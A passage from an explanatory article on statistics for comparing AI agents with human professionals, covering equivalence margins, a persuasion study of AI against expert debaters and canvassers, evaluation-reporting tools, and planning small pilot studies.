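| Equivalent within the margin | −0.4 (−3.9 to 3.1) | "The agents and professionals were equivalent within the 5-point margin that we set in advance." |
| Both | −2.0 (−3.6 to −0.4) | "The agents did slightly worse than the professionals, but the difference was smaller than our 5-point margin." |
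| Undecided | −3.0 (−8.9 to 2.9) | "We could not tell whether the agents and professionals differed or were equivalent. The agents could be 9 points worse or 3 points better." |

The "different" result doesn't show that the agents are more than 5 points worse, because the interval includes a shortfall of only 3.5 points. That claim would require the whole interval to be below −5.

None of the example sentences uses "human-level" or "comparable", because readers can't tell which of the four results those words describe. A paper's abstract should also name the agents, the kind of professional and the kind of task. The abstract of the invented study could read: "On office tasks from one insurance company, five agents scored 0.4 points lower on average than experienced professionals (95% interval 3.9 lower to 3.1 higher). The whole interval is within our margin of 5 points."

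### A strong real study: AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed many of these steps. They ran four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI model or a human persuader. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

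The human comparison group consisted of 132 randomly recruited laypeople, 87 winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters could win bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the topics a week in advance. If the AI had beaten only unmotivated online workers, the result would be weak evidence of how it compares with experts.

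AI models were 6.0 points more persuasive than the elite debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers (interval 4.3 to 7.5). In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and conversations with canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences between persuaders and for repeat participants, so they didn't count thousands of conversations as thousands of independent persuaders. In the first two experiments, slightly more people dropped out in some conditions than in others, so they calculated how far selective dropout could have changed the result and found that the AI stayed ahead.

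Their registered plan was to recruit as many participants as time and money allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations in each human condition. They did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed. The plan was less informative than a power calculation, but it still stopped them from ending the study when the results looked good.

Blinding was probably incomplete. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person, but the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, which no human could manage. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that disabling copy and paste may have slowed the persuaders down. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human condition, but they mean the study compares AI with people working under restrictions.

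### Could coached experts really "tie" the AI?

In the second experiment, 43 elite debaters received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have said. They still trailed the unrestricted AI by 4.1 points. The researchers also tested an AI that had to imitate the debaters' pace, with messages of about 51 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. According to the abstract, coached experts "could tie" this constrained AI.

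The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6, p = 0.96). The main text gives no equivalence margin or equivalence test, but the interval is narrow enough to be useful.

The confidence interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.84 points, so the 90% interval runs from about −1.4 to 1.3. The two would pass an equivalence test with any margin above about 1.4 points. They would easily pass with a margin of about 2 points, which is half of the unrestricted AI's lead over the coached debaters and seems reasonable to me. I would call this good evidence of a tie, although anyone choosing a margin now has already seen the data.

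Coaching may not have produced the tie. It raised the debaters' persuasiveness by an estimated 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the data are consistent with no benefit. Slowing the AI down had a much clearer effect and lowered its score by 4.2 points. Shortening the claim to "coached experts can match AI" could also lead readers to miss that the AI was deliberately restricted.

The September 2026 follow-up, which was not preregistered, handles significance well. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer significant. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the difference between the two effects directly instead of relying on that contrast, and found that the AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4.

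### Checklists, official guidance and software

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a public tool that collects AI test results and shows what is missing from each report. It checks four things:

- whether the report gives the settings that someone would need to repeat the test
- how much of a 28-field form the available documentation fills in
- whether the developer or an outsider reported the score
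- whether scores from different sources or setups diverge by more than 5%

Of about 50,000 combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. No test had a link in the preregistration field. The tool is useful for finding gaps, but its 5% rule doesn't account for sampling error, so it applies equally to small and large tests.

For human baselines, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for the number of participants and how the researchers recruited them. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why, offer another reference point and justify it.

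Official guidance covers parts of the problem. Keller and colleagues recommend stating the assumptions behind an analysis and show how mixed-effects models can give more precise estimates. NIST also published a draft guide to running automated tests and invited comments until 31 March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, followed in July 2026 with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It says that human baselines "should themselves be statistically robust" and advises evaluators to balance statistical power against cost. But it excludes the interpretation of results, where many human–AI comparisons go wrong.

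Two free software packages do much of the arithmetic. One, *evalci*, takes a table with one row per item and returns a difference, an interval and a p-value. Its main paired test randomly flips the sign of each item's difference many times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one. The package can also resample whole clusters, correct for multiple comparisons and estimate how many items a study needs.

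The other package, evalstats, is for small tests. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to choose the methods for evalstats. The package reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items, and Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100, because they were usually too narrow.

evalstats can also correct the scores of an AI grader. People grade a random sample of the results, and the software uses the AI's errors on that sample to adjust its scores on the rest. Suppose an AI grader passes 74% of the agents' work and 69% of the professionals'. If the sample shows that it overrates agents by 3 points and underrates professionals by 1, the basic correction gives 71% and 70%, and most of the agents' lead disappears.

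Arawjo found that this correction can still be necessary when AI and human graders agree closely. On rating scales, the risk of a false alarm was often highest when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually consider excellent.

The correction reduces hand grading only modestly. If the AI grader's scores explain 40% of the variation in human grades, Arawjo's formula implies that hand-grading 500 of the invented study's 3,780 results would give about as precise an estimate as 770 human grades without the correction. With a margin of only 5 points, it is better for people to grade all 3,780 results.

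Both packages mainly compare AI systems on shared items. Arawjo notes that evalstats's intervals for comparing separate groups of participants still need validation. A study like the insurance company's, which samples both professionals and tasks, still needs its own mixed-effects model or a bootstrap that resamples both.

### When experts are scarce

The most common objection to a design like this is that nobody can recruit 120 experts. With 20 professionals, the invented study's power could not rise much above 80%, even with unlimited tasks and runs, because differences between the professionals alone would give a standard error of 1.8 points.

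Narrowing the claim can increase power. If the company has exactly 20 professionals and only wants to know how the agents compare with them, those people are the whole population rather than a sample. The design with 610 tasks would then have 91% power instead of 57%. The paper would have to say that the result covers only this team.

Researchers can also make better use of each expert's time by giving experts different tasks. Widening the margin until the study has enough power is not legitimate, because the consequences of a failed task don't depend on how many experts were available.

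### When the models are out of date

Recruiting people takes months, and companies may replace the agents in the meantime. Running the agents takes only a few days, so researchers can collect the human results first and register a rule for choosing the agents, such as "the version on sale the day after the last professional finishes".

Researchers can also reuse the human results. Testing one new agent on the same 540 tasks would cost $6,480, less than a twentieth of the original study's cost. The tasks have to stay private, and any luck in the human scores will affect every later comparison. If the professionals happened to do unusually well, every new agent will look a little worse than it is. Researchers will also need to replace the baseline if professionals' skills or tools change.

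Because new models are released so often, researchers can register an analysis plan before the models they will test are available, so they can't adjust the plan to suit those models' results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried out its analysis on 14 existing models and registered a final version on 25 March 2026, along with rules for which future models would qualify. It then tested six models released after that date.

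### What a small study can report

A pilot is still worth running. Suppose five professionals and the five agents try 20 of the company's tasks, with two professionals per task. The standard error is about 9 points, so the pilot can reliably detect only gaps of 25 points or more. It can also show whether the instructions are clear, how long the tasks take and whether the graders agree. A single success shows that an agent can do a particular task at least once.

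A pilot also helps with planning, but only roughly. A standard deviation estimated from 20 tasks could easily be a quarter too high or a third too low. The number of tasks the main study needs is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it could be about 0.6 to 2.1 times the number calculated from the pilot. Researchers should plan for the higher end if they can.

Small studies are more valuable if researchers publish the result of every attempt, so that others can combine the studies. Matching the precision the company needs would take about 26 pilots of this size, each with new professionals and tasks but the same agents and grading rules.

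If the professionals pass 70% of the pilot's tasks and the agents 68%, an honest report would read, "The agents' pass rate was 2 percentage points lower than the professionals'. On similar tasks, it could be anywhere from 20 points lower to 16 points higher, so this study cannot show whether the two rates are within 5 points of each other."
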